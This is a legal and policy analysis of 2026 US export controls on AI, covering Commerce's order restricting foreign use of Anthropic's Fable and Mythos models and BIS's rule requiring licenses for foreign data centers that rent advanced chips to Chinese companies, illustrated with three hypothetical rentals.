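The weights fit best, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. But they stay on the servers when someone uses Claude, so a control on weights would affect Anthropic's foreign employees and hardly any customers. Rozenshtein adds that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the jailbreak.

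A model's answer does reach the user, but it counts as technology only if it is information necessary to develop, produce or use another item covered by the EAR. Instructions for building a controlled hacking tool might qualify, but a summary of a lease would not. Lutnick's letter did not mention answers or identify any controlled item that they would help someone make. Commerce would have to defend a ban on all answers as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop the dangerous ones.

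Commerce could also argue that the model as a whole is technology. Mayer Brown says Commerce has never before treated a model, as distinct from its weights or source code, that way. The EAR's definition of technology includes "models," but the word has been there since at least 1996 and was not chosen with systems like Claude in mind.

### Does using a hosted model release technology?

Even if the model is controlled technology, a deemed export requires a "release" of it. The Harvard Law Review essay on the order argues that ordinary use is probably not a release. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that having only potential access to technology is not one, because neither reveals the technology. A Fable user sees the model's answer but not its weights, source code or design.

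Commerce's best reply is that a developer could distill a model by sending it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay compares distillation to working backward from object code, which computers run, to the human-readable source code that programmers write. An expert can sometimes recover something like the source code, but the EAR still exclude object code from deemed exports. Since handing over object code is not a release despite that possibility, the essay argues that answering a question should not count as a release just because distillation is possible.

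This comparison is persuasive for ordinary users but less so for a laboratory that is distilling a model, because the laboratory is acquiring some of the model's abilities and not just a theoretical chance to do so. Commerce could have limited its order to distillation but applied it to all foreign use.

The order is also hard to reconcile with BIS's three cloud opinions, which were still on the agency's website at the end of June, according to Mayer Brown. BIS can change its interpretation, but Lutnick's letter did not withdraw the opinions. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both cite the Remote Access Security Act as further evidence that BIS lacked this power. That evidence is weaker, because legislators sometimes propose a bill to confirm a power that an agency may already have.

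If Commerce's reading were correct, it could affect many American companies that sell software over the internet. It would have less effect on chip rentals inside the United States, because the deemed-export rule covers technology and source code, and a rented Nvidia chip is a commodity. Commerce would need a further argument to treat a foreigner's use of a chip in Virginia as an export.

### The Harvard comparison of EAR and IEEPA authority

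The Harvard essay examines whether the government could have based the order on IEEPA instead. It finds that each set of powers has something the other lacks, and calls the result a "checkerboard of authority in which no single regime squarely supports the directive."

The EAR already let Commerce act by sending a letter to one company. They also contain the deemed-export rule, which Congress appears to have accepted over the years, but they require both an item and a release. BIS could not avoid the deemed-export theory by putting the models on its control list, because the list had no suitable entry. The AI Diffusion Rule would have created one for model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025. The essay also calls the EAR's exception for widely distributed software a "plausible out" for Anthropic. That exception looks weak for Fable, because Anthropic made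 its software widely available to use but did not distribute it.

IEEPA avoids the problem of release because it can cover services, as OFAC's Russia ban shows. A subscription to Claude could fall under the same broad language. The essay considers Executive Order 13873, the 2019 order on foreign technology in American networks, as a source for the emergency that IEEPA requires.

It still finds this route "even shakier" than the EAR, for several reasons. IEEPA exempts informational materials, which might include a model's answers. The 2019 order concerns imports from foreign adversaries and requires officials to determine which countries or persons are adversaries, so it fits badly with a ban on serving every foreigner. OFAC also has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter. Commerce cannot simply use OFAC's view that cloud services are transactions to widen the meaning of "release,"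 because the two agencies' powers come from different statutes.

The essay makes a good case against the order Lutnick issued. It overstates one difference, because ECRA also forbids BIS from controlling items that IEEPA's information exemption protects. The president also would not have to use the 2019 order. A new emergency could support a narrower ban, though the information exemption would still be a problem for hosted models.

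The lawsuit challenging the order ended before a court resolved these questions. Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that the order exceeded the authority granted by both ECRA and IEEPA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that the company dropped the case after access returned.

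In August, five senators were still asking the administration whether it would use export controls to restrict foreigners inside the United States, and under what authority. Their letter, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), also asked about changes to models that officials request while raising the possibility of an export control. OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 on June 26 after discussions with the administration. Once Commerce had sent one developer an export control letter, others had a reason to cooperate without receiving their own.

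### Checking nationality, location or a name on a list

Under the June order, an Indian engineer at a bank in San Francisco could not have used Fable, but an American colleague could have. A ban based only on location, like OFAC's ban on IT services to Russia, would treat both alike. The Entity List would restrict neither of them unless the bank was listed. Lutnick's letter restricted access by location as well as nationality, because it required a license for exports to any destination. If access to a model counts as an export, Anthropic needed a license to serve even an American living in Shanghai.

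The three tests also require different information. A provider can estimate a user's location from an internet address and billing details, although a virtual private network can hide it. It can check a customer's name and owners against a list, although a shell company may escape notice. Nationality is harder to establish because credit cards and internet addresses do not reveal it, so the provider would have to ask each person for a passport or proof of residence.

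Business accounts make this even harder. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies that they may need to control who uses the models through internal tools and autonomous agents, as well as through direct logins. A bank that had built Fable into its software might have to stop the Indian engineer from using Fable there, even if the engineer had never opened a Claude account.

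The June 26 letter largely replaced the nationality test for Mythos with a list of approved organizations. Anthropic had to recognize the organization, and the organization's foreign employees could then use the model. This was practical for Mythos, which had few users, but would have been far less practical for Fable, because everyone not on the list would have had to wait for Commerce to add them. The Entity List, by contrast, names the customers who are restricted and leaves others free to buy.

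Checking each engineer's passport would add little when a single company rents a large number of chips. INF Tech's American founder, Qi Yuan, would pass a nationality test, but a test based on the company's headquarters would classify INF Tech as Chinese regardless of who logged in.

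## The November 2026 rule on data centers that serve Chinese companies

Since November 19, 2026, BIS has required a license to supply advanced chips to any foreign data center that rents a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. A company counts as Chinese under this rule if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance counts. BIS regulates the chips and makes the license depend on who will use them, rather than declaring that a rental is an export.

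### Two earlier attempts to control the cloud through the chip

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, formally BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, on January 15, 2025, in its last week in office. The rule would have required a license to send advanced AI chips almost anywhere in the world, with exceptions to ease shipments to close allies. It also added a control on the weights of the most advanced unpublished models.

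The control on model weights was one way to restrict cloud rentals. In its *AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS told cloud providers to treat it as a red flag if they would be helping a company headquartered in certain countries to train a controlled model. BIS was presumably concerned that the customer would take the finished weights home. But the control covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and INF Tech's chips in Jakarta would need about 500 days to perform that many.

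In May 2025, after industry and allied governments protested, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The text stayed in the EAR for another eighteen months, and Morrison Foerster writes that companies could not be sure which parts were still valid. The November 2026 rule removed most of it, including the control on weights. BIS kept one important part, the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. Under that rule, a chip made abroad is subject to the EAR if its manufacturer used certain American technology, which is why BIS can control Nvidia chips made in Taiwan.

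The second attempt was part of the licenses for H200 sales to China, which have been available since January 2026. BIS set out the conditions in the Federal Register (2026). Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers, and the seller must show that the sales will not divert factory capacity from those customers. An independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. The buyer must check its own customers and keep unauthorized parties, such as companies on the Entity List, from using the chips remotely.

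The Bureau of Industry and Security also requires a list of remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there. For a data center in Beijing, the list could include nearly all of its customers. For most of 2026, a company selling H200s to Beijing had to submit this list, while a company selling the more powerful Blackwell chips to Jakarta did not.

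### What section 744.24 requires

The new rule adds section 744.24 to the EAR. A company needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it knows that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power, directly or indirectly, to a company from Macau or a country in Country Group D:5. That group consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Computing power is significant if it exceeds 12 million in total processing performance (TPP), BIS's measure of a chip's power. The requirement also covers related software and technology, and servers that contain the chips. The rule uses the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because a presidential order required agencies to do so.

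Under the rule, the Chinese company's use of the chips hardly matters, with one exception for recommender systems. Under May 2025 guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the seller needed a license only if it knew that the model would serve a weapons or military-intelligence purpose. BIS now reasons that this much computing power can train or run models capable of supporting weapons development, cyber-espionage or disinformation, whatever the customer's stated plans. The change makes the seller's task easier, because it has to find out who owns a tenant, which is hard, rather than what a general-purpose model will be used for, which can be impossible.

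BIS expects exporters and data centers to investigate their customers thoroughly, including whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls those customers, even through other companies. The word "indirect" in the license requirement also means a Chinese company can't avoid the rule just by having a broker sign the lease.

BIS will review applications case by case, a milder policy than the presumption of denial that Megaspeed's suppliers face. The rule lets officials block a rental but does not require them to. An administration that wanted better relations with Beijing could approve many of these rentals without changing the rule.

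The rule also has no de minimis exemption. Normally, a product made abroad can be exempt from the EAR if controlled American parts make up only a small share of its value, usually up to 25 percent. A Malaysian company could not avoid this rule by arguing that the American chips were a minor part of a large computing system it had assembled itself, because Section 744.24 applies to the chips whatever system they are in.

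### Chips that are already abroad

Suppose a data center in Osaka buys 1,000 H100s for Japanese hospitals and a year later rents all of them to Alibaba. The data center needs a license before it lets Alibaba log in, even though it ships nothing. It also needs a license if it bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export.

BIS can do this because ECRA defines an in-country transfer broadly, as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country. BIS treats the switch from serving Japanese hospitals to serving Alibaba as such a change, and it requires the data center's owner or operator to get the license.

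This is where the rule comes closest to requiring a license for the rental itself. A data center could object that its use of the chips never changed, because it rented them out before Alibaba became a customer and still does. It could add that BIS itself, in a 2009 opinion, treated a rental as a service in which the customer receives no item. BIS could fairly answer that the statute refers to a change in end use and doesn't mention delivery, and a court would have limited room to second-guess the agency.

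BIS gave data centers that were already serving a large Chinese tenant when the rule came out 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions." Applying by the deadline is apparently not enough, so a data center may face restrictions because BIS was slow to process its application.

Because the threat concerns future chips, it should worry Datasection, which has been expanding quickly and needs Nvidia's next generation. It matters less to an owner that has filled its building, has a tenant committed for five years and can manage without new American hardware.

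### What 12 million TPP means in chips

*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (BIS, 2023) introduced TPP, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. If the product differs between bit lengths, the highest counts. TPP excludes the speeds Nvidia advertises for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros.

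An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. Dividing 12 million by 15,832 gives just under 758 chips. The table applies the same calculation to newer chips, using Nvidia's published speeds.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Most chips a data center can rent out without exceeding 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 |
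| GB200, the Blackwell version in 72-chip racks | 40,000 | 300 |
| B300 | about 54,000 | 222 |

All the large rentals on record are far above the threshold. INF Tech's 2,304 chips in Jakarta come in 72-chip racks and have a combined TPP of about 92 million, nearly eight times the threshold. The rule would allow at most four such racks. The 5,000 B200s in Osaka that Tencent reportedly rents have a combined TPP of 180 million, or 15 times the threshold. ByteDance's planned 36,000 chips in Malaysia would have a combined TPP about 120 times the threshold.

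A Chinese company that stays under the limit could still rent roughly $9 million worth of B200s a year at the price of Datasection's Osaka contract, about $3.10 per chip per hour. That is enough to adapt existing models, train small ones and answer many users' requests. But if the company used the chips at 40 percent of their top 16-bit speed, it would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so the limit rules out training a leading model from scratch.

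BIS chose to measure how much hardware a customer can use at once, while Commerce's 2024 proposal on cloud customers would have used the total number of operations in a training run. The new measure is easier to apply because a data center operator knows how many chips a contract covers before the customer logs in, and doesn't have to estimate how long training will last or how efficiently it will run. One drawback is that the measure ignores duration, so 800 H100s for a weekend exceed the threshold but 700 for three years do not.

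The rule adds up the chips in "linked data centers" to keep operators from staying below the limit by dividing a tenant's chips among several buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing they sell to Chinese customers from the rest.

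The linking rule does not obviously prevent a Chinese company from renting 300 chips from each of ten unrelated providers. This would work badly for training a single large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly over very fast connections. It would work much better for inference, or for training in which a model generates many answers for a program to grade, because each cluster can generate answers on its own.

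It is also unclear how to count several small Chinese tenants in one building. Morrison Foerster describes the threshold as applying to computing power for "companies" from the listed countries, while the law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, describes it as applying to computing power for "an entity." A cautious operator would add up the computing power of all such tenants. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and how to add up computing power to be key topics in the public comments, due by January 19, 2027.

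### The exception for recommender systems

The license requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems," which choose the videos, products or advertisements that each user sees. BIS mentions online retailers and social media companies and says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. ByteDance and Alibaba run very large ones, so the exception could cover much of their computing abroad.

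It also creates a problem that the rest of the rule avoids, because a data center can establish once that ByteDance is Chinese but would have to keep track of what ByteDance is running. The same chips can train a video app's recommendation model in the afternoon and a language model overnight. Both are forms of AI training, and a provider that sees only power use and network traffic may struggle to tell them apart.

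A provider could keep ByteDance's recommender on a separate cluster, check that the cluster's size fits the number of users, and ask ByteDance to certify how it uses the cluster. These steps would make large-scale cheating risky, but probably not small-scale cheating. BIS could have limited the exception to a fixed number of chips or required an audit above a certain size. The exception may be the easiest part of the rule to abuse as long as it relies mostly on what tenants say.

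### A license requirement for five countries

The second main part of the rule applies even where there is no Chinese tenant. Anyone sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or transferring them within one of these countries, now needs a license. BIS chose these countries because it sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion," meaning the chips could end up with someone other than the stated buyer. The requirement covers H100s for a Singapore university or for an Indonesian bank that wants to detect fraud.

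Companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt from the country requirement if the supplier meets certain reporting duties. Microsoft can therefore equip a data center in Malaysia without waiting for BIS approval, while a local competitor has to apply. The exemption has some logic, because the US government can more easily investigate and punish an American parent. It also gives American cloud companies a considerable commercial advantage in a fast-growing market.

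The exemption doesn't extend to section 744.24, so Microsoft would need a license to buy chips for Malaysia if it planned to rent 1,000 of them to Tencent. Japan and Australia are not among the five countries, so Datasection needs a license for chips in Osaka or Sydney only if they will serve a large tenant from a listed country.

The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. If Chinese demand moved to the Philippines, for example, the secretary could add it without BIS having to design a new control. The rule also warns that governments that "tolerate evasion" could face import restrictions, new license requirements for chips and a lower status in the US export control system. ECRA deals with exports, so the import restrictions would need a different legal basis.

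Qualifying shipments already on their way got a 30-day grace period. A smaller part of the rule concerns chip factories. BIS presumes that certain advanced chips are controlled data center chips unless the factory can show otherwise, and the rule narrows the ways to show this when the chip's designer is from a restricted country. This makes it harder for a Chinese company that can't rent Nvidia chips to have its own design made abroad.

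### Rentals that remain outside the rule

Section 744.24 does not cover data centers in the United States, so Tencent could rent a whole building in Virginia for ordinary commercial work without a license. The United States is now one of the few places where a Chinese company could rent a large Blackwell cluster this way. Out of caution, however, few American providers may want such a customer in the current political climate.

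The headquarters test no longer covers an AI start-up founded in Beijing if it genuinely moves its management to Singapore and has no Chinese parent, even if most of its engineers stay in China. BIS also tells data centers to investigate Chinese ownership and control, so the move would raise questions, but the license requirement depends on where the company and its ultimate parent are headquartered.

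The rule also does not cover chips that fall outside the EAR. This gap is limited because the foreign direct product rule extends the EAR to many chips that foreign companies design and make. The main alternative is Chinese hardware such as Huawei's Ascend chips, and BIS warned in May 2025 that using those could break the EAR, since Huawei had probably obtained them in violation of US controls. China also has few AI chips to spare for export. The gap could grow over several years, especially if the rule leads data center operators in Southeast Asia to see American suppliers as unreliable.

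### The dispute over past rentals

The rule also raises doubts about rentals that companies had considered legal. According to Morrison Foerster, it makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centers that gave Chinese companies remote access. If those data centers needed licenses all along, their suppliers could face penalties for sales they made years ago.

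The disagreement is probably about what the word "for" means. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to third countries "for" a company with a Chinese headquarters or parent. On a broad reading, a data center operator that orders chips to fulfill a contract with a Chinese tenant is buying them for that tenant. The Jakarta deal would be an awkward case for the industry because Indosat bought its racks only after INF Tech had signed.

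The stronger evidence supports the narrow reading, that the 2023 requirement applied only to chips going to a Chinese buyer. BIS's text gives the example of a Chinese cloud provider operating abroad and does not mention a foreign provider with a Chinese tenant. BIS's 2009 opinion also supports this reading, as does its 2023 request for comments on cloud providers, which suggests that it did not think it had already dealt with them. Wiley states that US export controls did not previously bar data centers from providing this kind of access. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls," which suggests that the existing controls did not cover these rentals.

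If the original sale of a server needed a license and had none, General Prohibition Ten might forbid the owner to repair it. In May 2026, BIS confirmed the 2023 requirement but added that, "until further notice," this guidance did not require "bona fide" data center operators to stop using or servicing their chips. It also pointed companies to its procedure for reporting their own violations. Owners now have to decide whether applying for a license by February would amount to admitting that they should have had one earlier.

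### Why the Treasury wrote an export control

In its press release, BIS (2026) makes the unusual statement that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. The Treasury therefore chose to work through Commerce's regulations instead of its own sanctions.

The administration gave no reason in the press release, but several are easy to see. First, a Treasury ban would not ordinarily bind foreign data center operators such as Indosat and Datasection, whereas an export control affects them because they need Nvidia chips. The Treasury could have threatened them with secondary sanctions, but that would have been a much harsher step against companies in friendly countries.

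An export control was also faster and legally safer. BIS could issue it as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented. The control needed no new emergency declaration and was less likely to be overturned in court.

Diplomacy may have played a part too. ABC News reports that the rule came out the day President Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping for the third time that year during a fragile trade truce. A license requirement is easier to defend at such a meeting than sanctions on Tencent, because it names no Chinese company and officials can still grant licenses.

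The statement about authorship may also reflect the two departments' quarrel over the delay in listing Megaspeed. Commerce may have named the authors to distance itself from a rule it had not wanted, or the White House may have named them to make clear who had pushed for it. Either way, the Treasury directed the policy without using its own legal powers. As a result, the rule leaves out data centers in the United States, which a Treasury ban on services would have covered.

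### Reactions in Washington, Beijing and Southeast Asia

In the Select Committee on the CCP's statement *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), Representative John Moolenaar called the rule "an important step." Industry lawyers worried more about the details. Morrison Foerster wrote that the industry had generally expected some of the changes but not others, and advised companies to raise concerns with BIS directly or through trade associations. Companies that rent out chips now have to trace their tenants' owners, and those with several sites may have to redesign their networks.

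On November 17, China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Beijing showed that it can follow through when it restricted rare earths in the dispute that led BIS to suspend its 50 percent rule for subsidiaries. That suspension ends on January 10, 2027, about five weeks before existing data centers must have their licenses. Both governments will therefore have to decide early in 2027 whether the truce can survive stricter enforcement. China's largest technology companies are already moving money toward Chinese chips.

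Singapore's first response was to protect its reputation. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) quotes a government spokesperson saying that the country does not "condone companies using their association with Singapore" to get around other countries' laws. *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that two ministries said the next day that they were studying the rule and talking to affected companies and US officials. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, was in San Francisco that day. She sought "trusted access" to chips for legitimate businesses (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). Her request is reasonable because the five-country requirement makes a Singapore hospital apply for a license over what companies like Megaspeed may have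 done.

Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, warned that the crackdown "could snuff out the region's data centre boom." Malaysia has the most to lose. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that the country has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021 and that analysts expected closer scrutiny to slow the industry's growth. The size of the slowdown will depend on how many of the new data centers were planned for Chinese tenants and how quickly BIS grants licenses for the others.

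The Malaysian government at first told data centers to comply. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that Johari, a government minister, said the government would notify 117 approved data center projects once Washington officially communicated the requirements. The rule was then a day from taking effect. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reports calls for more guidance and support for the companies involved.

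On December 1, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim took a firmer position, accepting the rule for American firms but rejecting limits on investors from other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). This is almost the reverse of the BIS rule, whose five-country requirement exempts American companies and applies to everyone else. Malaysia can't block the rule, because a seller in California or Taiwan needs the license whatever Anwar accepts. But BIS relies on local authorities to inspect data centers and trace missing servers. If Malaysia stopped helping, Washington would have to decide whether to carry out its threats against governments that tolerate evasion.

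## Three chip rentals tested under each instrument

Every instrument, including the November 2026 rule, stops some rentals and not others, depending largely on who owns the chips, where the chips are and who signs the contract. Three invented rentals help compare the instruments. The customer in each is a Shanghai-headquartered start-up that trains commercial language models, or the start-up's subsidiary. The start-up is not on any US list, no company on such a list owns any of it, and nobody involved knows of any military work.

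- Rental A, Batam: the start-up rents 2,000 B200 chips from an Indonesian operator, which already owns them and runs them in a data center on the island of Batam.
- Rental B, Virginia: the start-up rents 2,000 B200s in Virginia from an American cloud provider.
- Rental C, Tokyo: the start-up's wholly owned Singapore subsidiary rents 200 B200s in Tokyo from a Japanese provider. The subsidiary has its own office, engineers and customers in Singapore.

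No American works on the Batam or Tokyo deals. The price in Datasection's Osaka contract is about $3.10 per chip per hour. At that price, renting 2,000 chips costs $54 million a year and renting 200 costs $5.4 million.

| Instrument | A: Batam | B: Virginia | C: Tokyo | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury ban on AI computing services, copied from the Russia ban | No, unless an American takes part | Yes | No | Needs a new executive order |
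| Blocking sanctions on the start-up | Indirectly, through dollar payments and secondary sanctions | Yes | Indirectly, as in Batam | Needs a new executive order |
| Entity List, with the start-up on it | No | No | No | In force, but the start-up is not listed |
| Section 744.24 | Yes | No | No, below the threshold | In force |
| Commerce's special measures on cloud accounts | No | Only after a finding about hacking | No | No final rule |
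| Remote Access Security Act | Yes, if BIS writes a rule | Yes, if BIS writes a rule | Yes, if BIS writes a rule | Not law |

"Yes" means that the rental would be illegal without a license. Under the rules now in force, only the Batam rental needs one.

### Why a services ban stops Virginia and misses Batam

A Treasury ban modeled on its Russia ban would clearly cover the Virginia rental, because an American company would be selling computing power to a customer in China. The ban would apply even if the servers were in Malaysia. The provider could try to sign through a foreign subsidiary, which OFAC does not count as a US person under most of its programs. But Executive Order 14071, the basis of the Russia ban, also forbids Americans from approving, financing or facilitating a foreign company's deal that they could not make themselves. The American parent would probably violate the ban if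 the subsidiary needed its approval or engineers.

The same clause gives the Treasury limited power over the Batam rental. An American bank could not lend the Indonesian operator money for this contract, and an American manager at the operator could not approve it. If the start-up's founder were a US citizen, as INF Tech's is, signing the lease might count as facilitation too. Companies that know the rule can usually keep Americans out of the deal.

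The Tokyo rental falls outside a services ban for two separate reasons, since the supplier is Japanese and the customer is in Singapore.

Blocking the start-up would directly forbid only the Virginia rental, but it might well end all three. Under OFAC's 50 percent rule, the Singapore subsidiary would automatically count as blocked, no matter how few chips it rented. The Indonesian and Japanese providers would each have to weigh one customer against their access to dollars and the risk that OFAC would block them next. A provider earning $5.4 million a year from the contract would probably drop it at once. The start-up would also lose its American software subscriptions, its dollar payments and most of its foreign suppliers. That is far more than the government needs to take away if it is worried about computing power.

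Putting the start-up on the Entity List would stop none of the rentals, because the start-up doesn't receive an item in any of them. BIS could try to argue otherwise about the Batam rental. It now treats a data center's switch to a large Chinese tenant as an in-country transfer of the chips, and it might say that a listed tenant becomes the chips' new end user however few it rents. So far BIS has applied this reasoning to the chips' end use, and only above a threshold. Listing the Indonesian operator instead would hamper its future purchases but would not switch off the 2,000 chips it already has.

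### Why chip controls stop Batam and miss Virginia

The 2,000 chips in Batam have a total processing performance (TPP) of 72 million, six times the threshold in section 744.24. The operator needs a license before it lets the start-up log in, even though the chips stay in Batam.

The Bureau of Industry and Security says the section applies to data centers "wherever located," which seems to include Virginia. But Nvidia's sale to a data center in Virginia is not an export, so it needs no license. The gap also extends beyond rentals. A Chinese company may still build its own data center in the United States and use it from abroad, as Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags*, an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

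The Tokyo rental comes to 7.2 million TPP, or 60 percent of the threshold. BIS counts the Singapore subsidiary as Chinese because its parent is in Shanghai, so the provider could rent it only 133 more B200s without a license. If the provider also rented 200 chips to another Chinese company, the total would be 14.4 million TPP, which is above the threshold. The rule is unclear about whether rentals to different tenants are added together, but a careful operator would apply for a license.

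Ten rentals like the one in Tokyo contain as many chips as the one in Batam. Tang and Tran report that several specialists consulted by their institute said the government may have to set its threshold ten times lower than the size of job it wants to control if a customer can split a sensitive job across about ten clusters. That would lower the threshold in section 744.24 to 1.2 million TPP, or 33 B200s, which cost about $900,000 a year to rent. The Tokyo rental would then need a license, but so would many modest ones. To catch a customer who used several names, providers would also have to compare payment details and login times across accounts, including those of innocent universities and small companies.

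The Remote Access Security Act could cover all three rentals because it would let BIS regulate the access itself. Even the narrower Senate text includes the Singapore subsidiary, whose ultimate parent is Chinese. But BIS would choose the threshold, and if it kept 12 million TPP, the Tokyo rental would again not be covered. If Congress passes only the provision on overseas data centers that the defense bill reportedly contains, the Virginia rental will not be covered either.

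Commerce's special measures do not fit any of the three rentals well, because they target hacking and would not bind the Indonesian and Japanese providers.

### How fast each instrument works

Once an executive order exists, the Treasury can ban a new category of services with a two-page document. Commerce can act even faster by writing to a single company. Anthropic shut down two models within hours of receiving a letter from Commerce. A similar letter to a server maker could hold up a shipment to Indonesia, but it could not stop the Virginia rental unless Commerce was prepared to argue that using a chip over a network is an export.

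In practice, speed has depended more on politics than on procedure. BIS issued a rule three years after asking for comments about cloud providers, and Commerce has still not finished its rule on cloud accounts. The Treasury has never used its powers to ban AI computing services to China, so its speed there is untested.

Nvidia restricted these rentals before the government did. On November 9, Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that the company's cloud partners faced a 51 percent quota for non-Chinese customers. If that quota applied to each operator's capacity, the operator in Batam could not have rented all its chips to the start-up, even if the law allowed it. Nvidia can enforce such a condition by refusing to sell more chips, without a national emergency or a public comment period.

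### How precisely each instrument works

Section 744.24 applies according to headquarters country and number of chips, so it can cover low-risk rentals and miss high-risk ones. A supplier needs a license to rent 2,000 chips to a Shanghai hospital group that will use them to read medical scans. Renting 200 chips to a Chinese arms maker does not trigger the section, although the older rules on weapons and military intelligence might apply if the supplier knew what the chips were for.

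A services ban based on location would treat that hospital group the same way and would miss the Tokyo rental. Blocking sanctions identify the target exactly but restrict nearly everything it does. The Entity List is equally exact, but it barely restricts a company that only rents chips.

Companies have also gone beyond what the November rule requires. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, according to Nanos and colleagues, who cite press reports including one by Chosun Biz. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not ship servers already on order. Banks put loans for related projects on hold, and some data centers with Chinese tenants tried to sell their Nvidia chips. The rule itself allows a seller to ship with a license, and American-owned data centers in those countries may not need one. SemiAnalysis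 estimated that companies had delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion in AI cloud business since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That figure does not separate the business the rule was meant to stop from business with no Chinese tenant, which probably accounts for some of it.

### Fault and fines

Under strict liability, OFAC can impose a civil fine on a company that did not know it was breaking the rules. If the start-up hid behind a Canadian shell company to rent the Virginia chips, the American provider could be liable under a services ban or blocking sanctions even if it had checked the shell company's documents. A special measure under IEEPA would probably work the same way.

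BIS also applies strict liability to most civil violations, including sales to a company on the Entity List. Section 744.24, however, requires a license only if the supplier has "knowledge" of the Chinese tenant, so an operator in Batam that made serious inquiries and was still deceived would not have needed one. The House version of the Remote Access Security Act sets a standard between these two, since a provider could face a civil fine for negligence.

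The maximum civil fines under IEEPA and ECRA are nearly identical. Both limit the fine for each violation to a fixed amount or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The January 2025 inflation adjustment set the fixed amounts at $377,700 under IEEPA and $374,474 under ECRA. For large rentals, twice the transaction value is the higher limit. The provider could be fined up to $109 million for a year of the Virginia rental and, if a services ban covered it, up to $11 million for a year of the Tokyo rental.

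For the Batam rental, the maximum depends on what BIS counts as the transaction. If BIS counts the year's lease, the maximum is again $109 million. If it counts the transfer of the chips, the maximum depends on their value. At the price Indosat paid for its racks, 2,000 chips would be worth about $87 million, and the maximum would be about $174 million.

An honest mistake costs much less. Under OFAC's guidelines, if a company reports its own violation and OFAC does not consider the case egregious, the starting penalty is half the transaction's value, capped at $188,850 per violation at the 2025 amounts. If OFAC treated each monthly bill in Virginia as a violation, the starting penalty for a year's rental would be about $2.3 million. The gap between that and $109 million gives a provider a strong reason to check its customers and to report violations when the checks fail. BIS's guidelines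 also reward companies that report themselves.

Criminal cases require proof that the defendant acted willfully. Both statutes then allow a fine of up to $1 million per violation and up to 20 years in prison for individuals.

Each agency's largest penalties run to hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2023, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance agreed to pay OFAC $968 million, and Seagate, an American maker of hard drives, agreed to pay BIS $300 million for sales to Huawei. OFAC also has longer to build a case, because Congress gave it ten years in 2024, twice the usual time limit for federal civil penalties.

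Fines work best against companies with property in the United States, such as the provider in Virginia. An Indonesian operator with no American assets could ignore a fine. The serious threats to that operator are the Entity List and the "temporary export prohibitions" that BIS mentions in the November rule, because both would cut off its supply of chips.

### Licenses and the staff to check them

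An executive order from 1995 gives agencies 90 days to decide an export license application or pass the dispute to the president, and that period can be paused while the applicant supplies more information. The November rule also gives data centers with existing Chinese tenants only 90 days to obtain a license, so an operator that applied on the first day could still be waiting when the 90 days end. This is a real risk, since Reuters reported in August 2025 that thousands of applications were stalled at BIS.

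OFAC has no fixed deadline for individual licenses, and applicants can wait many months. But if a services ban for China turned out to forbid something harmless, such as renting chips for weather forecasts, OFAC could permit it for everyone in a day by issuing a general license. BIS could do much the same for section 744.24 by writing a license exception, though so far it has exempted only recommender systems.

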